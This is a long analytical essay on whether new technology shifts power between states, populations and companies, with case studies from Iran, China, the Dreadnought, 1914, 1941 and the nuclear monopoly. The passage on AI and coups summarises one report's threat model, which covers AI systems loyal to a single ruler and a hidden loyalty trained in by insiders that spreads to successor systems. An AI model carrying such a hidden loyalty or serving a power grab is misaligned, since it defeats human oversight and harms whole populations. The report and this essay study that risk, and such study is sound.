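Iran's forces stayed loyal to the government. Protests over the currency's collapse began in Tehran at the end of December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet, and over the next days its forces shot into crowds in many cities. The authorities acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. The Revolutionary Guards, who have their own ideology and large business interests, had good reason to fear the end of the regime. Government forces ended the protests mostly with firearms of a kind that the Bangladeshi police also had.

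Populations can still bring down governments, though less often than in the 1990s and rarely while the security forces stay united. They usually remove only the ruler, and the state's lead in force passes to whoever rules next. Sometimes the army decides who that is. Egyptians forced out President Mubarak in 2011, and two years later the army overthrew his elected successor.

### Surveillance and protest in China

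Many people in the 1990s expected information technology to weaken governments. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty over the internet and no means of enforcing their rule there. In 2015 Roberts concluded in *The Nation-State* that states had needed time to adapt to the technology and had then done so. China built a censorship system that covered about 600 million users, and the United States built a surveillance system that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Phones, card payments and number-plate cameras also produced records of daily life that no earlier government had.

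Governments install such tools where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to test whether the tools prevent protest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues tried to address this problem in *AI-tocracy* (2023) by combining almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts with 9,267 incidents of unrest from a database of news reports. Local governments bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

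Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by using changes in the weather, which affect how likely people are to protest but are outside police control. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition. The firms that won police contracts also went on to develop more software, including commercial products, so repression and innovation supported each other.

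Using the weather makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison of places would, but other explanations remain possible. Local governments that bought the most software may also have hired more police or paid more informers, which could have kept people at home. News reports are a weak measure of unrest in a country that censors news, and the best-equipped areas may also be the best at keeping protests out of the papers. Few protests of the kind in the data threatened the government's survival.

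Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found that digital surveillance in China was associated with more arrests of selected opponents and less spending on public services. Better information lets a government identify its critics, so it has less need to buy everyone else's goodwill. Beraja and colleagues' *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest at home.

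In November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Ürümqi, people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the Chinese government's harsh Covid rules. Surveillance had not prevented these protests, but it made a second wave dangerous to organise. Police used phone location data to find participants and visited or detained some of them. Within two weeks, the government had still dropped most of the rules. The main reasons were probably the spread of the virus and the damage to the economy, though the timing suggests that the protests contributed.

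Movements can use AI too. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), a workshop report by Chenoweth, describes how Russian activists ran an algorithm over footage from polling-station cameras in 2018 and found people stuffing ballot boxes. The Russian government then stopped releasing the footage. Workshop participants also suggested that AI could help movements find infiltrators, map a regime's supporters and plan their tactics. These uses would save small organisations a lot of work, but a government can often withdraw the data they depend on, as Russia's did.

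### Police and soldiers who cannot refuse

Engels argued that insurgents on the barricades won when soldiers wavered, and wavering soldiers also brought down most of the governments that have fallen to protest since 1945. A machine that did a soldier's work would remove this weakness, if it obeyed. Better cameras help a government find its opponents, but somebody still has to arrest or shoot them, and AI has so far had little to do with that. Chenoweth thinks governments use AI mainly to dominate information, choose whom to repress and divide movements, and much less to keep their own forces from defecting.

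*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, notes that anyone who seizes power needs many people to cooperate, including officers, officials and technicians. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a very small group might seize power without them. The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order the army and civil service to use AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a system, which might then pass it on to later systems it helped to build. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattack and weapons design.

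*Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh's study of coups, argues that officers mostly try to end up on the same side as everyone else, so the plotters win if they can make their success look certain. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 failed to do this. Members of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, commanders waited to see what others would do, and the coup collapsed in three days. This hesitation would not arise with machines that carried out orders regardless of what other units did.

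No government has yet replaced a large part of its police or army with machines, and there are several reasons to doubt that any will soon. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, even when the technology itself improves fast. They are writing about the economy in general, but an army also has strong reasons for caution, since its weapons could fail or be turned against it. Robots also need fuel, spare parts and electricity, and the workers who supply these could strike.

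It is also unclear how much automation would change. The Chinese government in 1989 and the Iranian government in 2026 found enough people willing to shoot, so automation would mostly give rulers like these a greater margin of safety. It would matter more where soldiers are likely to refuse, which includes most democracies. It could also matter long before it was complete. If cameras, software and drones let 10,000 loyal men do work that once took 100,000, a ruler would have far fewer people to pay, vet and watch.

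Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or office control the most capable ones. Protesters have relied on people refusing orders out of conscience, and the first proposal would have machines refuse in a similar way. It would also give great power to whoever decides which orders the machines should refuse. A company that writes such rules limits elected governments as well as dictators, and in 2026 the United States government objected to such limits.

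### Insurgents and cheap drones

The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, after a war in which the United States spent about two trillion dollars and controlled the air throughout. American forces had driven them from power in 2001 and could have kept them out of the capital for as long as Washington was willing to pay. By 2020 Washington was no longer willing, and it signed an agreement to leave. The Afghan army had about 300,000 men on paper, but it relied on American air support and on foreign contractors to maintain its aircraft. Once the contractors left, much of the air force could not fly, and many garrisons surrendered without a fight.

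In some ways this repeats Ireland in 1921, where the stronger side decided that winning was not worth what it would take. It shows that insurgents can outlast a foreign army that can go home, but it is much weaker evidence that they can outlast a government fighting for its own survival. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, although the Tigers had artillery, a small navy and a few light aircraft. A UN panel later considered it credible that as many as 40,000 civilians had died in the final months of the war.

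Drones might make it easier to check a state, since they are the kind of cheap, simple weapon that Orwell hoped for. In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, spring 2026), the political scientist Stephen Sims argues that small groups with AI-guided drones will be able to hit power stations, airfields and water works far from where they live. He expects weak states to lose control of large areas to warlords or companies, and strong states to respond by watching their own populations much more closely. New Books Network describes the result as a paradox in which states become more powerful at home and more vulnerable from outside.

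But governments carried out both of the attacks with which Sims opens. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck bombers as far away as Siberia with drones it had hidden in cargo trucks and driven deep into Russia. Twelve days later Israel launched drones from inside Iran against radars and missile sites. The drones were cheap, but learning where to send them took substantial resources. Ukraine's security service had prepared its operation for a year and a half, and Israel had an intelligence network in Iran that few armed groups could match.

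Armed groups' own use of drones provides better evidence. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters on Iraqi soldiers in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. They slowed the army but still lost the city. From late 2023 the Houthis in Yemen used drones and missiles to drive much of the world's container shipping away from the Red Sea, and Western navies often fired missiles worth a million dollars or more at drones that cost a small fraction of that. But the Houthis already ruled a large territory and received weapons and parts from Iran. In Myanmar, opponents of the 2021 coup built their own drones and used them to overrun army posts. The army then bought drones and jamming equipment in large numbers, mostly from China, and retook some of the ground it had lost.

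Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak "so long as there is no answer to it". Governments have answers to drones, and they can buy far more of them than a rebel group can. Armed groups can still make a region ungovernable or wear out a foreign power, but they seldom defeat a government that fights at home with loyal troops. So far, drones have done more to make these groups harder to suppress than to change the result. Guidance that resists jamming would help the rebels, because jamming is one of the cheapest defences against drones.

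### Companies

Private companies have governed territory and commanded armies before. The New Atlantis suggests the Hudson's Bay Company, which ruled much of what is now Canada under a British charter, as a model for AI and drone firms that take over where states fail. The East India Company took control of Bengal after its victory at Plassey in 1757, and William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts its army in 1803 at nearly 200,000 men.

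Even so, the British state dismantled the East India Company without a battle. In 1773 Parliament used the company's need for a government loan to begin regulating it. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading at all in 1833, and the Crown took over its territory and troops after the Indian rebellion of 1857. The company had plenty of influence, and many members of Parliament owned its shares, but Parliament could change its charter, its owners lived in Britain, and it depended on the Royal Navy. The Hudson's Bay Company likewise gave up its lands in 1870 for £300,000.

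Today's AI companies have no armies, and their data centres, staff and bank accounts are within a government's reach. In early 2026 Anthropic resisted a request from the US Defense Department, which was using its Claude models on classified networks. The department wanted permission for every lawful use, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

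Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The company's protection came from a court, which is part of the state. Anthropic had been able to refuse, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel it under a law for wartime production. But the government did not give way either, because it could turn to a competitor.

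Governments also decide where AI companies may sell. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia wrote off about 4.5 billion dollars. Its chief executive lobbied hard, and that summer the administration agreed to license the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia had changed the government's decision, but it still needed permission to sell.

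It is less clear whether the accord of 29 September 2026 shows companies checking the state. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, had signed a voluntary agreement under which the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies avoided binding rules, which could count as a success for them, but Trump had rejected such rules for his own reasons, and a later president or Congress could still impose them. Lobbying of this kind also works through the state. As Roberts points out, the old complaint that the rich have captured American politics would hardly matter if real power lay elsewhere.

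Investors acting together have sometimes checked a government when no single company could. Roberts recalls that in the early 1990s James Carville, an adviser to President Clinton, joked that he would like to be reborn as the bond market because it could intimidate everybody. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Investors sold its bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and within a month the prime minister had abandoned most of the plan and resigned. The government could not solve the problem by arresting people or finding a more willing supplier, because it needed money from thousands of lenders at once.

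A single AI company would have comparable leverage only if the government depended on its systems and no competitor could replace them. The US government did not depend on Anthropic in this way in February 2026. Even an irreplaceable company would risk seizure, since its machines and most of its staff would be on some government's territory. If a government took it over, sole access to its systems, which worries Davidson and colleagues, would pass from a few executives to a few officials.

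## Wars and near-wars over a rival's rising strength, 1807 to 1941

A government can take over its own companies, but it has no authority over a rival's shipyards, railways or oil wells. In Fearon's model, a state that expects a large and lasting fall in its power may attack while it can still win. Five well-known cases can be roughly compared with this model, and in two of them the government that feared such a fall did not attack.

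| Date | Who feared the shift | What was shifting | Expected within | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1807 | Britain | Danish warships that France might take over | weeks or months | seized the fleet |
| 1904–1908 | Britain | German battleship building | several years | built more ships |
| 1914 | Germany | Russia's army and railways | about three years | backed Austria, then declared war |
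| 1933–1939 | Britain and France | Germany's army and air force | two or three years | rearmed and waited |
| 1941 | Japan | its own oil reserves, and American shipbuilding | about two years | attacked |

### Copenhagen, 1807

Britain had been at war with France since 1803, and its victory at Trafalgar in 1805 left Napoleon without a fleet that could challenge the Royal Navy. Denmark was neutral but had a large navy. In July 1807 Napoleon made peace with Russia at Tilsit, and George Canning, the British foreign secretary, received reports that the two powers meant to bring Denmark into a league against Britain. By taking over the Danish fleet, Napoleon could have gained in weeks ships of the line that would have taken years to build.

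British ministers acted within days. They demanded that Denmark hand over its fleet for the rest of the war, and landed about 25,000 troops when the Danes refused. The British then bombarded Copenhagen with guns and rockets until it surrendered, killing many civilians. Britain took 18 ships of the line, 16 frigates and dozens of smaller vessels, and 42 of its men died.

Canning would not reveal the intelligence behind the attack, and his opponents in Parliament condemned it as an attack on a neutral country. Napoleon's letters later showed that he had been preparing an ultimatum to Denmark. But most of the Danish army was in Holstein, where the French would have invaded, so the Danes may well have meant to keep their ships out of French hands. The attack made Denmark an enemy of Britain until 1814. Russia also declared war on Britain that autumn, though it had already promised at Tilsit to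 do so if Britain refused to make peace.

Conditions for an attack were unusually good. Britain was already fighting France, Denmark was weak, and its whole fleet lay in one harbour. Napoleon could not quickly replace what he had lost. Every naval power had ships of this kind.

### HMS Dreadnought and Admiral Fisher

The raid on Copenhagen gave English a new verb, and a century later Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wanted to "Copenhagen" the German fleet. Germany had begun a large battleship programme at the turn of the century. According to one story, Fisher told King Edward VII in late 1904 that the navy should go to Kiel and force the German ships to surrender without a fight, and the king replied, "My God Fisher, you must be mad." No official record of the exact proposal survives, but ministers discussed the idea. Fisher raised it with the king again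 in 1908, and later complained that Britain had no statesman bold enough to give the order.

Fisher had more success with ship design. HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which far outnumbered Germany's. Germany began its first ship of the new type in July 1907, and the ship entered service in October 1909, so Britain's monopoly lasted just under three years. In a 1907 letter to the king, quoted in *Secret History*, Fisher claimed that Germany had started no battleship or large cruiser for 18 months and had been "paralysed by the Dreadnought". He was boasting to a patron, but the delay was real. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for the bigger ships, which took until the summer of 1914.

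An attack during those three years would have sunk ships that Germany could replace, and might have led Germany to use its much stronger army against France. Britain could keep its lead without a war by building faster, and in August 1914 it still had at least three dreadnoughts for every two of Germany's. Some ministers also doubted that war was coming. The International Churchill Society (2015) quotes Winston Churchill telling a political associate that he did not believe in "the theory of inevitable wars". Later, as the minister in charge of the navy, he proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building on both sides, but Germany declined.

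Britain did not attack, but talk of an attack caused fear in Germany, which German admirals used to argue for more ships. In February 1905 a junior British minister said publicly that the navy could strike before the other side had read of the declaration of war. In January 1907 parents in Kiel kept their children home from school because of a rumour that Fisher was coming.

### Germany in 1914

By 1914 German generals worried more about Russia than about Britain. Russia's new army programme would add nearly half a million men to its peacetime strength by 1917, and France was lending money for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German frontier much sooner. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise.

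Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser on 8 December 1912 that war was inevitable, "the sooner, the better", according to the diary entry in *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, published by German History in Documents and Images. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke objected that the navy would still not be ready by then, and that the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. Mental Floss recounts that in May 1914 he told the foreign minister there was "no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still pass the test.

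But 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* records that chiefs of the General Staff had called for preventive war before, in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and Germany kept the peace each time. It adds that the chancellor, not the army, controlled armaments policy. The diarist who described the December 1912 meeting wrote that it had "almost no results", because Moltke did not then propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that the meeting amounted to a decision for war, but almost all historians have since abandoned that view, and in 1988 Fischer denied having held it.

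The dispute is therefore mainly about what Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg wanted in July 1914. In *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war, with Austria on their side, to every other outcome. In his account, they ranked a local war against Serbia second, a negotiated peace third, the existing situation fourth and a continental war without Austria last. If this ranking is right, Germany was not gambling that Russia would back down, and would have been disappointed if it had.

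Copeland's best evidence is Germany's change in policy towards Austria. In the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, Austria and Russia both mobilised troops on their common border, and Germany held Austria back. Bethmann wrote to Vienna in February 1913 that using force would be a grave error when better conditions might be coming. By July 1914 the German army had completed its build-up, and he encouraged Austria to attack Serbia. On 6 July his secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded him saying that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". Two days later, by Riezler's account, Bethmann said that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have a chance of splitting its opponents. Copeland takes "still" to mean that Bethmann considered this only the second-best result.

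On 1 August, when it briefly seemed that France might stay neutral, Moltke remarked in front of the Kaiser that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. Copeland also points out that France would have preferred to wait until 1917, when Russia would be a more useful ally. At the end of July the French government pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the frontier. Fearon's model predicts this behaviour from a rising alliance, since it stood to gain by waiting.

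Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of international politics, accepts that German leaders had preventive motives but finds similar thinking in Russia and France. He thinks German leaders wanted a local war and accepted the risk of a larger one. In his view, their slowness to compromise is poor evidence that they wanted a general war, because governments in a crisis often hold out until the danger forces the other side to settle. He also faults Russia and France for giving little thought to terms that would have punished Serbia while leaving it independent. Copeland defines a preventive war as one that a government chooses over continued peace. He replies that French and Russian leaders talked of fighting now rather than later only after they had concluded that Germany was about to attack.

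Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the same forum, blames Germany too, but objects to calling the war preventive. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, and he does not think a vague future threat is enough to make a war preventive. Robert Jervis answers that German fears do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations. Schuker's objection also matters little in Fearon's model, which does not require the rising state to be hostile.

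Copeland relies heavily on a few sentences. Some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote the July pages of his diary after the war, and the single word "still" is weak evidence for a ranking of five outcomes. On the night of 29 July Bethmann also urged Vienna to stop at Belgrade and negotiate, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for general war unless he was only preparing to blame Russia. Trachtenberg's reading, in which Germany ran a risk it could have avoided, is closer to Fearon's and needs fewer assumptions about hidden intentions. On either reading, fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 made German leaders readier to fight in 1914. Domestic politics explains less, because Bethmann expected a war to strengthen the socialists and perhaps topple thrones, so he had little reason to start one to keep order at home.

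### Britain and France in the 1930s

Twenty years later the positions were reversed. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men with no tanks or military aircraft, so in 1933 France could have occupied much of the country. Hitler announced an air force and conscription in 1935, and in March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty prohibited. Britain and France did nothing to stop him.

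According to HistoryNet, the historian Joseph Maiolo finds that British leaders were convinced by 1933 that Germany was rearming aggressively, and that they chose to strengthen their own forces rather than risk war to enforce the Treaty of Versailles. Bad intelligence made Germany look more dangerous than it was. In 1936 the French high command estimated that Germany had nearly 300,000 men for the Rhineland, counting many policemen and party paramilitaries. The force that marched in was about a tenth of that size.

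Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British appeasement was meant to buy time. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to fight eventually. These leaders thought the balance of power had tipped towards Germany by 1936, but that British rearmament would tip it back by the end of the decade. If so, they had no motive for preventive war, because they expected to be stronger later. This differs from Powell's explanation, in which Britain held back until it was sure that Hitler could not be satisfied. Private letters give Powell some support. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler would keep his word.

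Fear of a new technology, the bomber, also contributed to their caution. British planners estimated in 1937 that German bombers could kill 600,000 people in sixty days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Because Britain overestimated the harm bombers would do, it was less willing to attack a country that was building them. Many leaders also remembered the losses of 1914–18, and France would not act without British support. In 1936 some British ministers feared that even a successful attack would leave Europe unstable and Germany resentful.

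Waiting had mixed results. Britain used the time to build a chain of radar stations and modern fighters, which it needed in 1940. Germany used the time too, and the arms factories and tanks it seized from Czechoslovakia in March 1939 strengthened the army that defeated France. The case for attacking in 1936 is easier to make in hindsight. At the time, the British and French governments would have had to start a war that their voters did not want, against an enemy whose strength both governments overestimated.

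### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since July 1937 and depended on the United States for fuel. Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"* puts the American share of Japan's oil imports at about 80 per cent. The obvious alternative source was the Dutch East Indies, where Japanese planners had long hoped to get oil peacefully, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a study of Japan's war planning. As late as March 1941, the navy had only an extremely rough plan for fighting the United States and Britain.

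In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the Dutch oilfields. The United States froze Japanese assets at the end of the month, which stopped Japan from paying for oil. President Roosevelt may not have planned a complete embargo. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, the State Department official Dean Acheson brought trade to a complete stop while Roosevelt was away, and Roosevelt let it stand, apparently because he did not want to look like an appeaser. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. Its navy thought the oil would last about eighteen months in a war.

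Each month of negotiation now reduced Japan's ability to fight. On 6 September an imperial conference decided that Japan should be ready for war by the end of October while talks continued, according to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from the Japanese government archive JACAR. On 12 October Prime Minister Konoe met his senior ministers in private. The foreign minister thought an agreement was still possible, but the army minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw from China. The navy minister had doubts about fighting the United States, but he didn't state them plainly and left the decision to Konoe. Konoe resigned within days and Tojo succeeded him. In November Tojo told another conference that Japan would be a third-class nation in two or three years if it waited.

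Japan faced a growing American navy as well as an oil shortage. Congress had ordered a huge naval expansion in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it away while Japanese forces took the oilfields. Japan's leaders did not think they could conquer the United States, and hoped it would tire of the war and negotiate.

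The embargo therefore did much to provoke the war that Washington had hoped to put off. The United States wanted to discourage Japanese expansion, but it cut off a supply that Japan could not replace, which gave Japan's leaders a deadline. This is why some writers now compare the embargo with limits on advanced chips. Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941* quotes the defence analyst Jeffrey Record's conclusion that Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction dictated the decision.

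However, the embargo was a response to a war that Japan had already begun in China and was about to extend. On 2 July, before the freeze, an imperial conference had approved advancing south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. To restore trade, Washington required Japan, among other things, to withdraw from China and Indochina and end its alliance with Germany and Italy. Japan could have had oil without a war by giving up its conquests, which American oil would have continued to fuel if there had been no embargo. But these points mainly concern blame. Even if the embargo was justified, it could still have brought the attack forward, and the rough state of the navy's plans in March suggests that it did.

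### Counting power shifts and pre-emptive wars

Five famous cases cannot show how often a shift in power leads to war. The best-known attempt to count such cases is by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. The trap is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and Sparta's fear of it.

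Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that Allison's terms are unclear, that he leaves out other causes, and that his selection of cases is biased. Historians remember rivalries that ended in war better than those that faded, so a list of memorable ones will make war look too common. Allison has conceded that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions. Between a 2015 article and the 2017 book, he dropped one case without a war and added another. Reviewers in the Texas National Security Review dispute his reading of several other cases.

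An explanation based on alliances fits the same sixteen cases about as well. In *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap*, nine of the ten rivalries that involved alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without alliances. With so few cases, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about 12 per cent of the time, so this explanation is not secure either.

Even a sound version of Allison's count would be weak evidence about preventive war, because it does not record whether the rising or the declining side started each war. He lists 1914 as a case of Germany rising against Britain, whereas Copeland argues that Germany attacked because Russia was rising. Allison also counts Japan in 1941 as the rising power, although its leaders attacked because they expected to become weaker.

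Pre-emptive wars seem to be rare. Of 67 wars between states since 1816, Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) classed only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. This supports Fearon's doubts about the two gunslingers, but it does not measure how often preventive wars occur. When preventive wars are included, the share rises to between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major wars since Napoleon, depending on the coding rules. The range is wide because it is hard to tell a leader's fear of the future from his other motives. Both counts include only wars, so they leave out cases like Fisher's proposal, in which somebody argued for an attack and the government refused.

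### How much of this concerned technology

Most of this evidence concerns power in general. Denmark's ships were of an old type, Germany in 1914 feared larger armies and more railway track, and Japan lacked a raw material. The cases are still relevant to a new technology because, in Fearon's model, the source of a shift in power doesn't matter if its size, speed and permanence are the same. But they do not show that governments react as strongly to an invention as to regiments, which are easier to count.

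Only the Dreadnought and the bomber provide evidence about new technology itself, and neither led to a preventive attack. Britain did not use its short monopoly on Dreadnoughts to destroy the German fleet, and fear of bombing made it more cautious in the 1930s. In both cases British leaders believed their factories and shipyards could preserve or restore Britain's position. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 had no such hope because Germany could not match Russia's population, and Japan could not match American shipyards or find enough oil at home. A government's belief that it can catch up may therefore matter more than whether the threat comes from a new technology, though there are too few cases to be sure.

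The Dreadnought is also a weak test of what a government would do about a decisive technology, because Germany could copy it within three years and it gave Britain no new way to defeat the German army.

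## The American nuclear monopoly, 1942 to 1954

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. Most governments expected the bomb to be decisive, but the United States did not go to war to keep its monopoly. This is the closest historical test of what a government does with such a lead. The United States had built the bomb because it feared Germany would have one first, and during the Second World War the Allies used force to prevent that.

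### The race against a German bomb

In 1942 the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, which cost about two billion dollars. The Allies knew little about Germany's progress, but they knew that German scientists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that can help a uranium reactor run. Such a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb. The only large source of heavy water in Europe was the Vemork hydroelectric plant in occupied Norway.

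Britain's first attempt to destroy the plant, in November 1942, failed when two gliders crashed. All 41 men in the raid died in the crashes or were killed by the Germans. On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant and blew up the heavy water cells, destroying about 500 kilograms of heavy water without killing anyone. The Germans had production running again within months. American bombers attacked the plant in November 1943, and the Germans then decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

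The German army had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor to work. The Allies did not learn this until late 1944, so they were racing a project that had almost stopped. In Fearon's terms, the raids added very little to the losses the Allies were already taking in the war, so even a small chance of a German bomb justified them. Vemork therefore shows what governments will do to a wartime enemy, but not whether they would start a war for the same purpose.

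In March 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, asked for a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, to be bombed because troops from the Soviet Union, then an American ally, were about to reach it. More than 600 American bombers wrecked the plant. Soviet scientists still found over 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and the head of their project thought the uranium saved them about a year.

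### Four years alone

Groves wanted to apply the same policy in peacetime. In January 1946 he wrote that if Americans were truly realistic, they would not let any country outside a firm alliance make atomic weapons. If one tried, "we would destroy its capacity to make them". But the United States had very few bombs then. The American totals below come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet totals are later estimates by private researchers.

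| Year | American weapons | Combined power (megatons of TNT) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |

Some other lists give higher numbers. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 235 American weapons in 1949 and 369 in 1950, but the pattern is the same. Even the official figures are higher than the number of bombs that were ready for use. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that it probably had parts for seven bombs and that none was fully assembled. A team of 39 men needed about two days to put one together.

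Bombers were also scarce. Until mid-1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry the bomb, all in one unit in New Mexico. It had about 60 by the end of that year and more than 260 by June 1950. The B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so it needed bases abroad.

American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years, while several of the project's scientists expected about four or five. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, helped by designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. Three weeks later, the CIA repeated both dates in a new estimate.

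The Soviet test came less than a year before the earliest date the CIA had estimated, so the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* overstates a little in saying that it came far sooner than Washington had thought possible. Still, the news was unwelcome enough that some officials resisted it. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, writes that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson preferred for a while to believe there had been a laboratory accident, even after air samples had confirmed the test.

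### The Baruch Plan

The United States first tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by agreement. In March 1946 a group led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and every plant that could produce material for a bomb. The group reasoned that inspectors alone might not catch a country that cheated, but if no country was allowed to run such plants, any plant run by a country would itself be a warning.

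Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that violators must be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

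Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and halted its own work while the United States kept its bombs. If the United States had then changed its mind, the Soviet Union would have had no bomb and no secrets left. Gromyko's terms would have left the United States without its main weapon and unable to check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Both sides faced a commitment problem because neither government could bind itself to complete the later steps.

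Acheson thought the demand for sanctions without a veto was a mistake. Punishing a great power meant war, whatever the voting rules were, so the demand gave Moscow a reason to refuse without making the treaty much stronger. On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

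A softer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and was unlikely to give it up for a promise. American willingness to agree to international control was also limited. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret strategy review of April 1950, concluded that effective control would require opening up the Soviet Union so far that it would amount to changing the Soviet system. It also warned that a sound agreement would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which would keep its larger army.

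### The case for an ultimatum: Russell and von Neumann

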